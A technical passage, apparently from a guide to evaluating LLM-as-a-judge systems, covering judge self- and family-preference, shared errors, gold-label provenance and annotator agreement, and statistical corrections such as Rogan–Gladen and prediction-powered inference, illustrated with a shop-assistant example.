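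Here δ allows for a lenient or strict judge, β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones, γ is self-preference and λ is family preference. GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their human scores warranted. The effects were small, but the measured self-preference was about as large as the 0.02-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could affect which model ranks higher. The method depends on the human scores capturing quality well, and the raters' agreement beyond chance was fairly low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. If the raters missed a real difference in quality that affected a judge's scores, the regression could count it as favouritism.

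A fully crossed panel, in which every judge family grades every candidate family, can separate family preference from quality without human scores. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four families of open-weight models. For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments in total. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gives that family's answers, where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and a tie or a verdict that flips when the order changes as one half.

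Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families mostly reflects the quality of the answers. By this measure, the Qwen judge favours Qwen by 16 points and the Yi judge shows no favouritism, but the panel as a whole also rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst. Let b_f be the strength of family f as a candidate and γ_ff the extra support it gets from its own judge. The comparison within one judge equals 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff), which includes the family's strength. Comparing how different judges treat the same family cancels that strength and leaves 4/3 × γ_ff.

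| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The lifts, calculated from unrounded figures, averaged 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Controlling for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons did not reduce the estimate. Familiarity may explain part of the lift. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families, and accounting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes the preference, since some other property could make a text both more predictable to a judge and more likely to be preferred.

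This panel found a family preference for Llama, while Spiliopoulou and colleagues found none. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Llama had the smallest lift of the four families and the studies used different Llama versions and forms of grading. Neither result settles whether a current judge has a family preference.

Most apparent self-preference disappears under a stricter baseline. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own answer when a competitor's was better. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to that competitor, and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, which reproduced four earlier experiments, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded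 this baseline.

On a set of maths problems, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 32.9% of its vote to its own wrong answers, but it gave 4.7 points more to other models' wrong answers, so the 32.9% alone doesn't show self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave 54.1% to its own wrong answers, and 20 points of that remained after the correction, although this result is based on only 20 problems.

### An impartial judge can still share errors

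The Llama judge in that experiment did not favour itself, but it still gave more than a third of its vote to wrong answers. The baseline correctly removes those votes from the estimate of self-preference, but they are still grading errors. A judge that treats equally good answers alike shows no favouritism, even if it passes the same wrong answer from every system.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant whether she can return a mug printed with her name. The shop does not take back personalised goods, but the rubric does not mention them. The assistant says yes because most return policies on the web are generous, and a judge from another developer passes the answer for the same reason. The judge would also pass the same answer from a rival assistant, so a test for favouritism would find nothing, and both assistants' scores would be too high.

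Choosing a judge from another model family is a reasonable precaution against family preference, but it does not establish that the judge's errors are independent of the system's. Shared errors may also change the ranking, because they may not raise every score equally. Kim and colleagues found that the inflation varied with a system's accuracy and provider.

### Measuring the overlap for each judge and system

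An evaluator can check a particular judge and system on tasks with trusted labels. The judge answers the tasks itself, without seeing the system's answers. The evaluator then marks both sets of answers against the labels, counts the tasks that both got wrong and calculates φ.

Suppose the evaluator of the earlier system, which gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, can choose between two judges that would each get 20 wrong. If their errors were unrelated to the system's, each judge would share 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8 errors with it.

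| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Questions that the judge and the system both get wrong | 15 | 9 |
| φ | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either judge, but B is the better choice for this system. A might be better for another system, so the evaluator has to repeat the calculation for every pair of judge and system. Where answers fall into categories, it also helps to count how often the judge and the system choose the same wrong category, because a judge that made a different mistake may still reject the system's answer.

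However, a plain correlation between models can be a weak guide to how a judge will behave. Kuai and colleagues measured the dependence among 18 models on 1,000 biology and psychology questions, then had three of the models judge answers to 1,000 law and business questions. They checked whether dependence predicted over-endorsement, which occurs when the answers a judge passes from one system are correct less often than the answers it passes from all systems together. Pearson correlation between models was almost unrelated to over-endorsement (a rank correlation of 0.06). A measure that adjusts for difficulty was moderately related to it (0.51), and the relationship held on a separate set of maths problems (0.44).

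The adjusted measure starts from how likely each model is to fail a task, given how many of the other models fail it. It averages

a × (Y₁Y₂ − p₁p₂)

over all tasks, where Y₁Y₂ is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise, p₁ and p₂ are their expected failure rates at that difficulty, and a is the share of other models that succeed. Suppose 90% of other models solve a task and our two models would each fail it 10% of the time. If both fail, the task contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.01), or about 0.89. On a task that only 20% of other models solve and our two would each fail 80% of the time, a joint failure contributes just 0.2 × (1 − 0.64), or about 0.07. The measure therefore gives most weight to surprising joint failures on easy tasks.

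Some of the relationship with over-endorsement may come from the systems' accuracy. Even if a judge has the same error rates for every system, a smaller share of the answers it passes will be correct when it grades a weak system, because it sees more wrong answers. Weak systems also have more failures to share. The measure's practical gain was also small. Reweighting the three judges' votes with it gave 88.2% accuracy, against 84.7% for a majority vote, but weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%. The measure is still worth calculating beside φ, since a high φ that disappears after the adjustment probably reflects hard tasks more than a particular link between the two models.

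Both measures are informative only if there are enough joint errors. Kohli's estimate for the whole panel stabilized after about 200 to 300 items, but an estimate for one pair depends on the tasks that both models fail, and two accurate models may both fail only a handful of tasks out of several hundred.

Answering a task is also different from grading someone else's answer with a rubric. After this first check, the evaluator should run the judge as it will be used and count the wrong answers it passes separately for each system, because its error rates can differ between systems. The shop's judge passed 24 of the assistant's 80 wrong answers. Comparing those 24 with the judge model's own answers to the same questions would show how many contain mistakes the judge model also makes.

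## Collecting gold labels from a source the judge was not built on

To count the wrong answers a judge passes, an evaluator needs to know which answers are wrong. The shop relied on its staff for this, but if they took their labels from the same old policy page as the rubric, the evaluator could not use those labels to find the mistake about the coat. An evaluator therefore has to choose the source of the labels before labelling starts.

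### Recording where each label came from

A provenance record is a short document that lists who or what produced each label, from which instructions, and after seeing which verdicts. It also lists which of those materials went into the judge. For the shop's 200 labels, it might look like this:

| Entry | The shop's record |
|---|---|
| Who or what produced the labels | Two members of the returns team |
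| Instructions and reference material | A labelling guide and last year's policy page |
| Verdicts they had seen | None |
| Materials that also went into the judge | Last year's policy page |

The last row shows the overlap. The shop could remove it by having the staff check each deadline with the manager who sets the returns policy.

The gold labels and the judge can also overlap through the labelling guide, for example when the model that drafts the guide later serves as the judge. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares several automated ways of scoring AI agents with labels from two people, and it reports which models were used at each stage. Im used Anthropic's Claude to draft the first labelling guide and OpenAI models as the judges. This rules out the most direct overlap, although models from different developers can still share errors.

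The agents in the study handled customer requests in tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates an airline and a shop. An agent talks to a simulated customer, uses tools to read and change a database, and must follow a written policy. The annotators and one version of the judge both used that policy. Sharing it is fairly harmless in a simulation, where the policy defines what the agent may do. A real shop's policy page only describes the policy and can be out of date.

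### Choosing which outputs to label

The gold set should come from the outputs the judge will grade, because a judge that does well on short test questions may do worse on real customers' long complaints. A simple random sample works, but it may contain few of the rare cases where mistakes matter most.

Im drew a stratified sample of 120 of the study's 2,160 episodes, each of which is one customer's complete conversation. Im grouped the episodes by domain, by the safeguards around the agent and by how the automated evaluators had disagreed, then drew from each group. Im weighted each sampled episode by the number of episodes it represented.

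The weights can change the result a lot. Suppose the shop's 1,000 answers include 900 routine ones and 100 about holiday returns, and the staff label 100 of each. The judge is wrong on 5 of the labelled routine answers and 30 of the holiday ones, which is 35 errors in 200, or 17.5%. But each labelled routine answer represents nine in the log, so it gets a weight of 9, while each holiday answer gets a weight of 1. The estimated error rate for the whole log is therefore (5 × 9 + 30 × 1) / 1,000, or 7.5%.

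### Giving each criterion its own label

An agent can solve a customer's problem by breaking the rules, so a single label for "success" may hide what went wrong. Im's annotators gave each episode three yes-or-no labels:

- Task correctness: the agent handled a legitimate request correctly, or properly refused an illegitimate one.
- Policy compliance: the agent did not violate the written policy.
- Commitment correctness: the agent changed the database when it should have and left it alone when it should not.

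For example, if an agent confirms a request correctly but applies it to the wrong item, the correct labels under the guide are "no" for the task, "yes" for policy and "no" for commitment.

The separate task and policy labels showed that the evaluators had different strengths. The benchmark's native scoring, which compares the final database with an answer key, agreed with the task labels on an estimated 81.8% of episodes but with the policy labels on only 65.3%. A rule that called every episode compliant would have agreed with the policy labels 68.8% of the time, more than any of the four automated evaluators in the main comparison.

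The commitment labels exposed a more serious failure. The annotators found 11 episodes in which the agent made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation against policy. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed all 11, and a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6. When Im gave Sol the policy document, it passed none of them, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators had labelled correct on all three criteria. A gold set made up mostly of failures would have made the policy document look like a clear improvement.

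The wording of each criterion matters too, because judges can read the same words differently. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) examines labels for hallucinations, which are false or invented statements by a language model. Benchmarks often produce these labels by comparing a model's answer with a short reference answer. Suppose the question is who wrote *Dracula*, the reference is "Bram Stoker", and a model answers "Bram Stoker, who was born in Dublin". The birthplace is true but absent from the reference, so the answer is a hallucination if the criterion is faithfulness to the reference, but not if it is factual correctness.

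The researchers took 300 questions from three datasets and collected answers from three models, which gave 900 pairs of question and answer. A human annotator labelled all of them for factual correctness. Seven models then judged the same pairs, first with a prompt that leaned towards faithfulness and then with one that spelled out factual correctness. These are the results for the two most capable judges, added up over the three answering models:

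| Judge and prompt | Correct answers wrongly flagged | Hallucinations missed | Total errors in 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness-style | 381 | 4 | 385 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness-style | 84 | 43 | 127 |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 76 | 47 | 123 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 54 | 58 | 112 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged content that was not in the reference, while Claude Opus 4.7 mostly behaved as if it had been asked about truth. The two judges made similar numbers of errors under the factual prompt, which stated the criterion explicitly. That prompt was also longer and more structured, but tests with another judge, GPT-5-mini, suggest that this was not the reason. Adding structure to the faithfulness prompt did not help, and shortening the factual prompt did no harm. A clear criterion was not enough for every judge, since Llama-3-8B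 missed many more hallucinations under the factual prompt.

The 385 verdicts counted as GPT-5.4's errors are wrong only if the benchmark is meant to measure factual correctness. Annotators judging faithfulness would have agreed with many of those verdicts. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the labels should measure before comparing judges, and then give annotators and judges the same definition.

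The study also has a gap in its provenance record. Annotators checked each answer against the reference first and could consult outside sources if that did not settle a claim. Valjakka and colleagues did not log how often annotators used outside sources, so readers cannot tell which labels were checked independently and which would repeat any mistake in the reference.

### Controlling what annotators see

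An annotator who knows that the judge passed an answer may look less carefully for mistakes, so some of their agreement with the judge would come from its influence. Im gave annotators the policy, the customer's situation, the full transcript and a record of every attempted change to the database. Im withheld all automated verdicts, the name of the agent's model, its safeguards and the benchmark's answer key.

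The annotators did not see the answer key, which they might otherwise have followed, so their labels could also test it. Native scoring failed 9 of the 55 episodes they had labelled fully correct. In those 9, the key may be too strict or the annotators may have missed something.

Blinding should remove verdicts without removing evidence. While auditing the packets, Im found that the software had cut off long tool results, and regenerated all the packets before labelling began. The main judge's input was also limited to 600 characters per result, so without the fix, the annotators and the judge could have missed the same facts. A similar limit caused errors elsewhere in the study, where a safeguard model that checked each of the agent's changes before it happened received only the first 800 characters of each message. It rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it could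 not confirm the order's status, which appeared at character 950.

An annotator who cannot see the verdicts may still share an evaluator's assumptions. Im, one of the two annotators, also designed the study and one of its four evaluators. That evaluator is a simple rule that compares whether a task called for a database change with whether one happened. The commitment label measures almost the same thing, so the rule and the label reflect one person's view of what matters. The annotators did not simply reproduce the rule, which missed 29 of the 53 episodes they failed on commitment. But annotators with no stake in the evaluators would have provided a stronger test.

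The second annotator, a product manager at QueryPie AI, where Im worked, took no part in designing the study. Im lists the shared employer as a threat to validity.

### Keeping the labels from before adjudication

When annotators disagree, evaluators often hold an adjudication meeting to settle on one final label. They should keep the original labels too, because the disagreements show how much confidence each criterion deserves. Im reports agreement for each criterion:

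| Criterion | Raw agreement | Cohen's κ | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task correctness | 84.2% | 0.686 | 0.685 |
| Policy compliance, first round | 65.0% | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Policy compliance, second round | 74.2% | 0.306 | 0.595 |
| Commitment correctness | 75.0% | 0.477 | 0.526 |

Cohen's κ adjusts for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. If pₐ is their observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

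κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

After the first round on policy compliance, the annotators held one meeting, as planned for this situation. They agreed to judge an episode by its final state, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected its mistake would still count as compliant. Both then relabelled all 120 episodes independently. Raw agreement rose by nine points, but κ fell slightly because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the expected chance agreement from about 0.49 to 0.63.

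Gwet's AC1 has the same form as κ but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the annotators' average rate of "yes" answers. This estimate falls as one answer becomes more common, so AC1 nearly doubled. The two statistics suggest opposite conclusions about whether the meeting helped. The annotators had also changed the question, which makes the two rounds hard to compare on any statistic. Im reasonably declines to rank the evaluators on policy compliance.

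The annotators settled 80 of the 360 labels by adjudication, and 62 of the 120 episodes had at least one disagreement. Im kept the original labels, so the analysis could be repeated using only those on which both annotators had independently agreed. Native scoring still beat the judge on task correctness, by 27.9 points compared with 23.4 on the full set, but the order of the evaluators on policy compliance changed. The main findings on the other two criteria therefore do not depend on the adjudicated labels. This check cannot establish that those labels are right, because the agreed labels probably come from easier episodes.

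### Items with more than one defensible label

People can disagree about a label without anyone being wrong. The customer's coat has one return deadline, so a member of staff who gives another is wrong. But if the shop also asks whether each answer is "helpful", one person may prefer a short reply, another may want more detail, and a third may think that either label is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025).

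The usual method is forced choice, in which each rater has to pick one label and the most common label becomes the gold label. The researchers instead ask for a response set, meaning every label that the rater considers reasonable. An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates three reasons why forced-choice labels vary: raters interpret the item differently, they make careless errors, or they accept several labels and have to pick one. It writes this as

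O = F(Eθ),

where θ is the share of raters who would hold each response set after careful thought, E describes their errors, F describes how they choose within a set, and O is the resulting share of forced choices.

Suppose 100 people rate whether an answer is helpful, and nobody makes a careless error. Thirty accept only "yes", 20 accept only "no", and 50 accept both. If 40 of those 50 choose "yes" when forced to pick one, "yes" wins by 70 to 30. If only 10 of them do, "no" wins by 60 to 40. The gold label flips although nobody's opinion has changed. With response sets, where raters mark every label they accept, the evaluator would record that 80% accept "yes" and 70% accept "no". These figures don't depend on which label the 50 would pick if forced.

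Forced choice can therefore penalise a judge for breaking ties differently from people, or favour a worse judge that breaks them the same way. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge selected by forced choice could perform up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. This was the largest gap they found, so an evaluator should not expect it on every task.

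An easier remedy for a yes-or-no question is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The shop could then accept either verdict from its judge on items labeled "maybe", or report them separately. If the deadline for the coat is uncertain, the shop should look up the policy instead of using "maybe".

### Tuning the judge and testing it on fresh items

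Gold labels are also useful for improving a judge. A team can read the answers its judge got wrong, rewrite the prompt and try again. To do this safely, it should first split the gold set into a tuning part, which it can use as often as it likes, and a test part, which it uses only after the judge is final. Any examples in the judge's prompt should come from the tuning part. Answers to near-identical questions should go in the same part, or the test part will contain items that the team has in effect already used for tuning.

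*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough version of this process at Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges. Senior experts explain how they assess AI answers about the news, and the company turns their reasoning into written standards. A largely separate group of experts then labels a gold set by those standards. An AI-assisted loop revises the judge, concentrating on the standards where the judge agrees least with the experts, and a person reviews each revision. The loop stops when agreement reaches the level found between human experts or no longer rises. The standards stay fixed throughout, so the company cannot raise agreement by changing what the labels mean.

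The resulting judge detected problematic news sources with a κ of 0.79 against the experts. Two AI coding agents wrote their own rubrics without the gold labels and reached 0.03 and 0.30. But they also lacked the experts' standards, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from repeated refinement. Much of it may have come from giving the judge those standards, which also made a large difference for GPT-5.4 in the hallucination study.

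Agreement on the items used for tuning will usually be too high, even if every revision is sensible. Suppose the shop writes ten versions of its judge's prompt, and each would be right on 82% of all answers. On 200 gold items, some versions will score above 82% and some below by luck. If their scores varied independently, the best of the ten would average about 86% on those items but would still be right on only about 82% of new answers. Real versions of a prompt tend to make similar errors, which reduces this gap, but revising the prompt to fix particular gold items widens it.

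Goldfarb and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the judge's final performance on separate test sets of about 150 to 160 items for their main measures. The judge's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses, was 0.81 for classifying sources into six types, 0.97 for identifying state-controlled outlets and 0.86 for deciding whether an answer was politically neutral. The 0.97 warrants some caution because the two experts agreed only moderately on state control in the test set (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69, compared with 0.93 on the tuning items). Few outlets in the test set were state-controlled, so a handful of disagreements lowered alpha substantially.

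A senior expert resolved disagreements into one label per item. When reasonable experts differ more deeply, the company consults a larger group and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this hides meaningful ambiguity, and that another panel of equally qualified experts might produce different labels. They also argue that AI companies cannot credibly grade their own products. The same concern applies to Forum AI, which built this judge, wrote its standards and measured its accuracy.

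A test set is no longer independent once its results influence the judge. If a team rewrites the judge's prompt because of a low score, the test items have become tuning items, and the team needs to label new ones before testing again. New items labelled from the same guide will show whether the judge fits its old gold set too closely, but their labels will repeat any mistake in the guide.

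## Measuring the judge against the gold set and correcting its scores

Once the judge is final and the staff have labelled answers that nobody used to tune it, the shop can count the judge's errors on those answers and use the counts to correct its pass rate. The standard methods treat every gold label as correct, so any labelling mistake carries over into the corrected score. We assume for now that all 200 of the shop's labels are correct.

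### Why raw agreement misleads

The shop's judge agrees with the staff on 164 of the 200 answers, or 82%. A judge that passed every answer would still agree with them on 60%. If 90% of the assistant's answers were correct, a judge that passed everything would agree with the staff 90% of the time, while the shop's judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity as now, would reach only 88%.

Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement. The judge passes 66% of the answers and the staff pass 60%, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with those rates would match on 0.66 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.40, or 53.2% of the answers. The observed agreement is 82%, so κ is (0.82 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532), or 0.62.

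Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement and κ for 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. One of their benchmarks, MT-Bench, has 2,391 comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two answers or calls a tie. The judges matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time, but their κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. With κ multiplied by 100, the gap between the two measures ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points across judges. The gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and about 10 on RewardBench.

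Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between agreement and κ on MT-Bench. Some of it seems to come from comparisons that people called a tie, which the agreement figures leave out and the κ figures apparently include. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people 84.9% of the time. With the one-third chance rate that Norman and colleagues give as the baseline, its κ would be about 0.77, but they report 0.51.

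The gap also shrinks as the judge improves, so a reader can't subtract a fixed amount from other published figures. It equals pₑ(1 − pₐ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

κ has a further weakness, which is that it changes with the mix of answers. If the assistant improved until 90% of its answers were correct, the shop's judge would have a κ of 0.47 instead of 0.62, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. Those two rates describe the judge separately from the mix, so an evaluator should report them alongside any agreement figure.

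### Judges that rarely catch a failure

Youden's J combines the two rates into one number:

J = q₁ + q₀ − 1,

where q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. The shop's judge has a J of 0.9 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.6. This is also the difference between its pass rate on correct answers (90%) and its pass rate on incorrect ones (30%). A judge that passes everything has a J of 0.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found judges with high agreement but a very low J. They asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

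Only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid, so these misses barely affected overall agreement. The table compares a judge that exactly meets those two thresholds with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught the most invalid feedback. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and the 7.5% share.

| Judge | Valid feedback passed | Invalid feedback caught | Agreement with experts | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
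| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% | 0 |
| At the two thresholds | 96% | 25% | 90.7% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 0.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts carry the most information about whether the feedback is valid, even though it has the lowest agreement of the three judges. Choosing by agreement would select the judge that passes everything.

A majority vote of all 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed the expert labels to choose the threshold of four. They studied one task, and several of the judges are now old, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But the same weakness can go unnoticed in any evaluation with few failures.

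### Correcting the pass rate

The judge's error rates make it possible to work back from its pass rate to the share of correct answers. Let θ be the share that is truly correct and p the share that the judge passes. The judge passes a fraction q₁ of the correct answers and a fraction 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones, so

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (1 − q₀) + θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1),

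and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the shop, p is 0.66, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, so θ = (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60.

The denominator is J, and the second equation shows why it matters. Each point of true accuracy adds only J points to the pass rate, so the shop's judge shrinks every difference between assistants to 60% of its real size. The size and direction of the error also depend on how good the assistant is:

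| Truly correct | Judge passes |
|---|---|
| 30% | 48% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

This judge overrates weak assistants and underrates strong ones. Its estimate is correct at a true pass rate of 75% only because the wrong passes and wrong failures happen to cancel out.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates, using 1,000 outputs to grade and 200 gold labels. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels near the point where the errors cancel. An interval around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

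That interval has to include the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the pass rate. If the evaluator grades n outputs, and the gold set has m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

Dividing by J² makes the correction very imprecise when the judge is weak. If J is 0.2, the standard error is five times what the terms in the brackets alone would give.

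### When the gold labels alone are better

The shop's staff found that 120 of the 200 gold answers, or 60%, were correct. Their labels alone give that estimate a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. The score from the judge, after the Rogan–Gladen correction, has a wider margin of about 10 points, even though the judge also graded the other 800 answers and was supposed to make the estimate more precise.

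Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats the labels alone. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.85 of each, even with unlimited verdicts and the most favourable share of correct answers, which is half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

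Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that usually makes better use of the same labels. Its original form takes the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the gold set. The shop's judge passed 66% of the gold answers, but only 60% were correct, so the shop would subtract 6 percentage points from the judge's pass rate on the other 800.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the gold labels and adjusts them:

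θ = (share correct in the gold set) + λ × (pass rate on the other answers − pass rate on the gold set).

If the judge passes a larger share of the other answers than of the gold answers, the staff may by chance have drawn a gold set with too many wrong answers, so the adjustment raises the estimate. PPI++ chooses the weight λ on the judge's scores that gives the estimate the smallest variance. If the judge is useless, λ is 0 and the estimate uses only the staff's labels.

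The original version is the same formula with λ = 1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction also fits it, with λ = 1/J. All the methods therefore differ only in how strongly they react to a difference between the two pass rates. Suppose the judge had passed 70% of the other 800 answers instead of 66%:

| Method | λ for the shop | Estimate if the other answers pass at 70% | 95% margin at the actual 66% |
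|---|---|---|---|
| Staff labels alone | 0 | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 0.51 | 62% | ±5.6 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | 64% | ±6.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 67% | ±10.2 points |

With PPI++, the 200 labels and the judge's verdicts together give an estimate about as precise as 289 labels would alone. This is a modest gain for 800 automatic verdicts.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge, provided that the gold set is a random sample of the outputs being graded. They also compared the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena. For each of three pairs of models, they treated a random 10% of the votes as gold labels and used two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, for the rest. Over 1,000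 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ averaged 0.27 to 0.30 in width, while those from Rogan–Gladen averaged 0.76 to 0.96, which is too wide to be useful on a scale from 0 to 1.

PPI++ also gains little precision from a poor judge. Each split had only 41 to 49 gold labels, and a standard interval from those labels alone would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added no precision in this test.

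Rogan–Gladen works better when the gold set is not a random sample of the current outputs. Suppose the shop improves its assistant in March so that 80% of its answers are correct, but keeps the gold set from February. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it passes 78% of the new answers. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct figure, (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.6, or 80%. The original prediction-powered inference gives 72% and PPI++ gives 66%, because both treat the old gold set as representative of the new answers. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the share of correct answers differed between the gold set and the test set.

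PPI++ is generally the better choice for an evaluator who can label a random sample of the current outputs. Rogan–Gladen is for reusing old labels, and it works only if the judge's error rates have not changed.

### How many failures the gold set needs

The number of incorrect answers in the gold set limits how well an evaluator can know the judge's specificity. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a random gold set of 200 answers contains only about 20 failures. A measured specificity of 0.7 then has a standard error of

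√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10,

so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The judge might miss half of the failures or only a tenth of them. Sensitivity, which rests on 180 correct answers, has a standard error of only 0.02. To halve the error on specificity, the shop would need four times as many failures, or about 80, and a random sample would have to contain about 800 answers to include that many.

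This uncertainty has little effect on the score of an assistant that is mostly right. The judge passes 84% of that assistant's answers, and the corrected score would be 88% with a specificity of 0.6 and 91% with a specificity of 0.8. The effect is larger if the shop uses the same error rates for a weaker assistant that gets half its answers right and has a raw pass rate of 60%. Its corrected score would be 40% with a specificity of 0.6 and 57% with a specificity of 0.8. Twenty failures may be enough to correct the first assistant's score, but they are too few to correct the second's or to support any claim about how many failures the judge catches.

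Labelling extra answers from those the judge rejected finds more failures, but it can make the judge's specificity look too high. Suppose the log has 1,000 answers, 100 of them incorrect, and the judge rejects 70 of the incorrect answers and 90 of the correct ones. If the staff label all 160 rejected answers and a random 40 of the 840 that passed, they will find the 70 incorrect answers that the judge rejected but only one or two of the 30 that it passed. Its specificity would appear to be about 98% instead of 70%. Giving each labelled answer that passed a weight of 21 would fix this on average, but the result would then depend on whether the staff drew one of those 30 incorrect answers or two. It is safer to oversample by something other than the verdict, such as the topic of the question, and weight the results.

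Panels of judges can need even more labels. Seven judges that each pass or fail an answer can produce 128 patterns of verdicts, and a method that estimates the true accuracy separately for each pattern will have few labels for most of them. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared such a method with simpler ways of combining seven judges. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and number of labels.

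### Using one system's error rates for another

Measuring the judge once and applying the same correction to every system it grades can give two equally good systems different corrected scores. An evaluator may want to do this because labelling a new gold set for every system is expensive.

Suppose assistants A and B are both correct 60% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.7 for A but only 0.5 for B, perhaps because B's wrong answers are more fluent. The judge passes 66% of A's answers and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%, of B's. If the shop corrects both with A's error rates, A gets the right score of 60%, but B gets

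(0.74 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 ≈ 0.73.

The raw scores gave B a false lead of 8 points, which the correction increased to 13. When two systems share error rates, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, so the correction can enlarge a false lead but never reverse it.

Fiedler gives a general formula for this bias. Let Δq₁ and Δq₀ be the judge's true rates for a system minus the rates that the evaluator borrowed. With enough labels to rule out chance, the error in the corrected score is

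[θΔq₁ − (1 − θ)Δq₀] / J,

where J comes from the borrowed rates. For assistant B, this is −0.4 × (−0.2) / 0.6, or 0.13. The lower J is, the more a small difference in error rates distorts the result.

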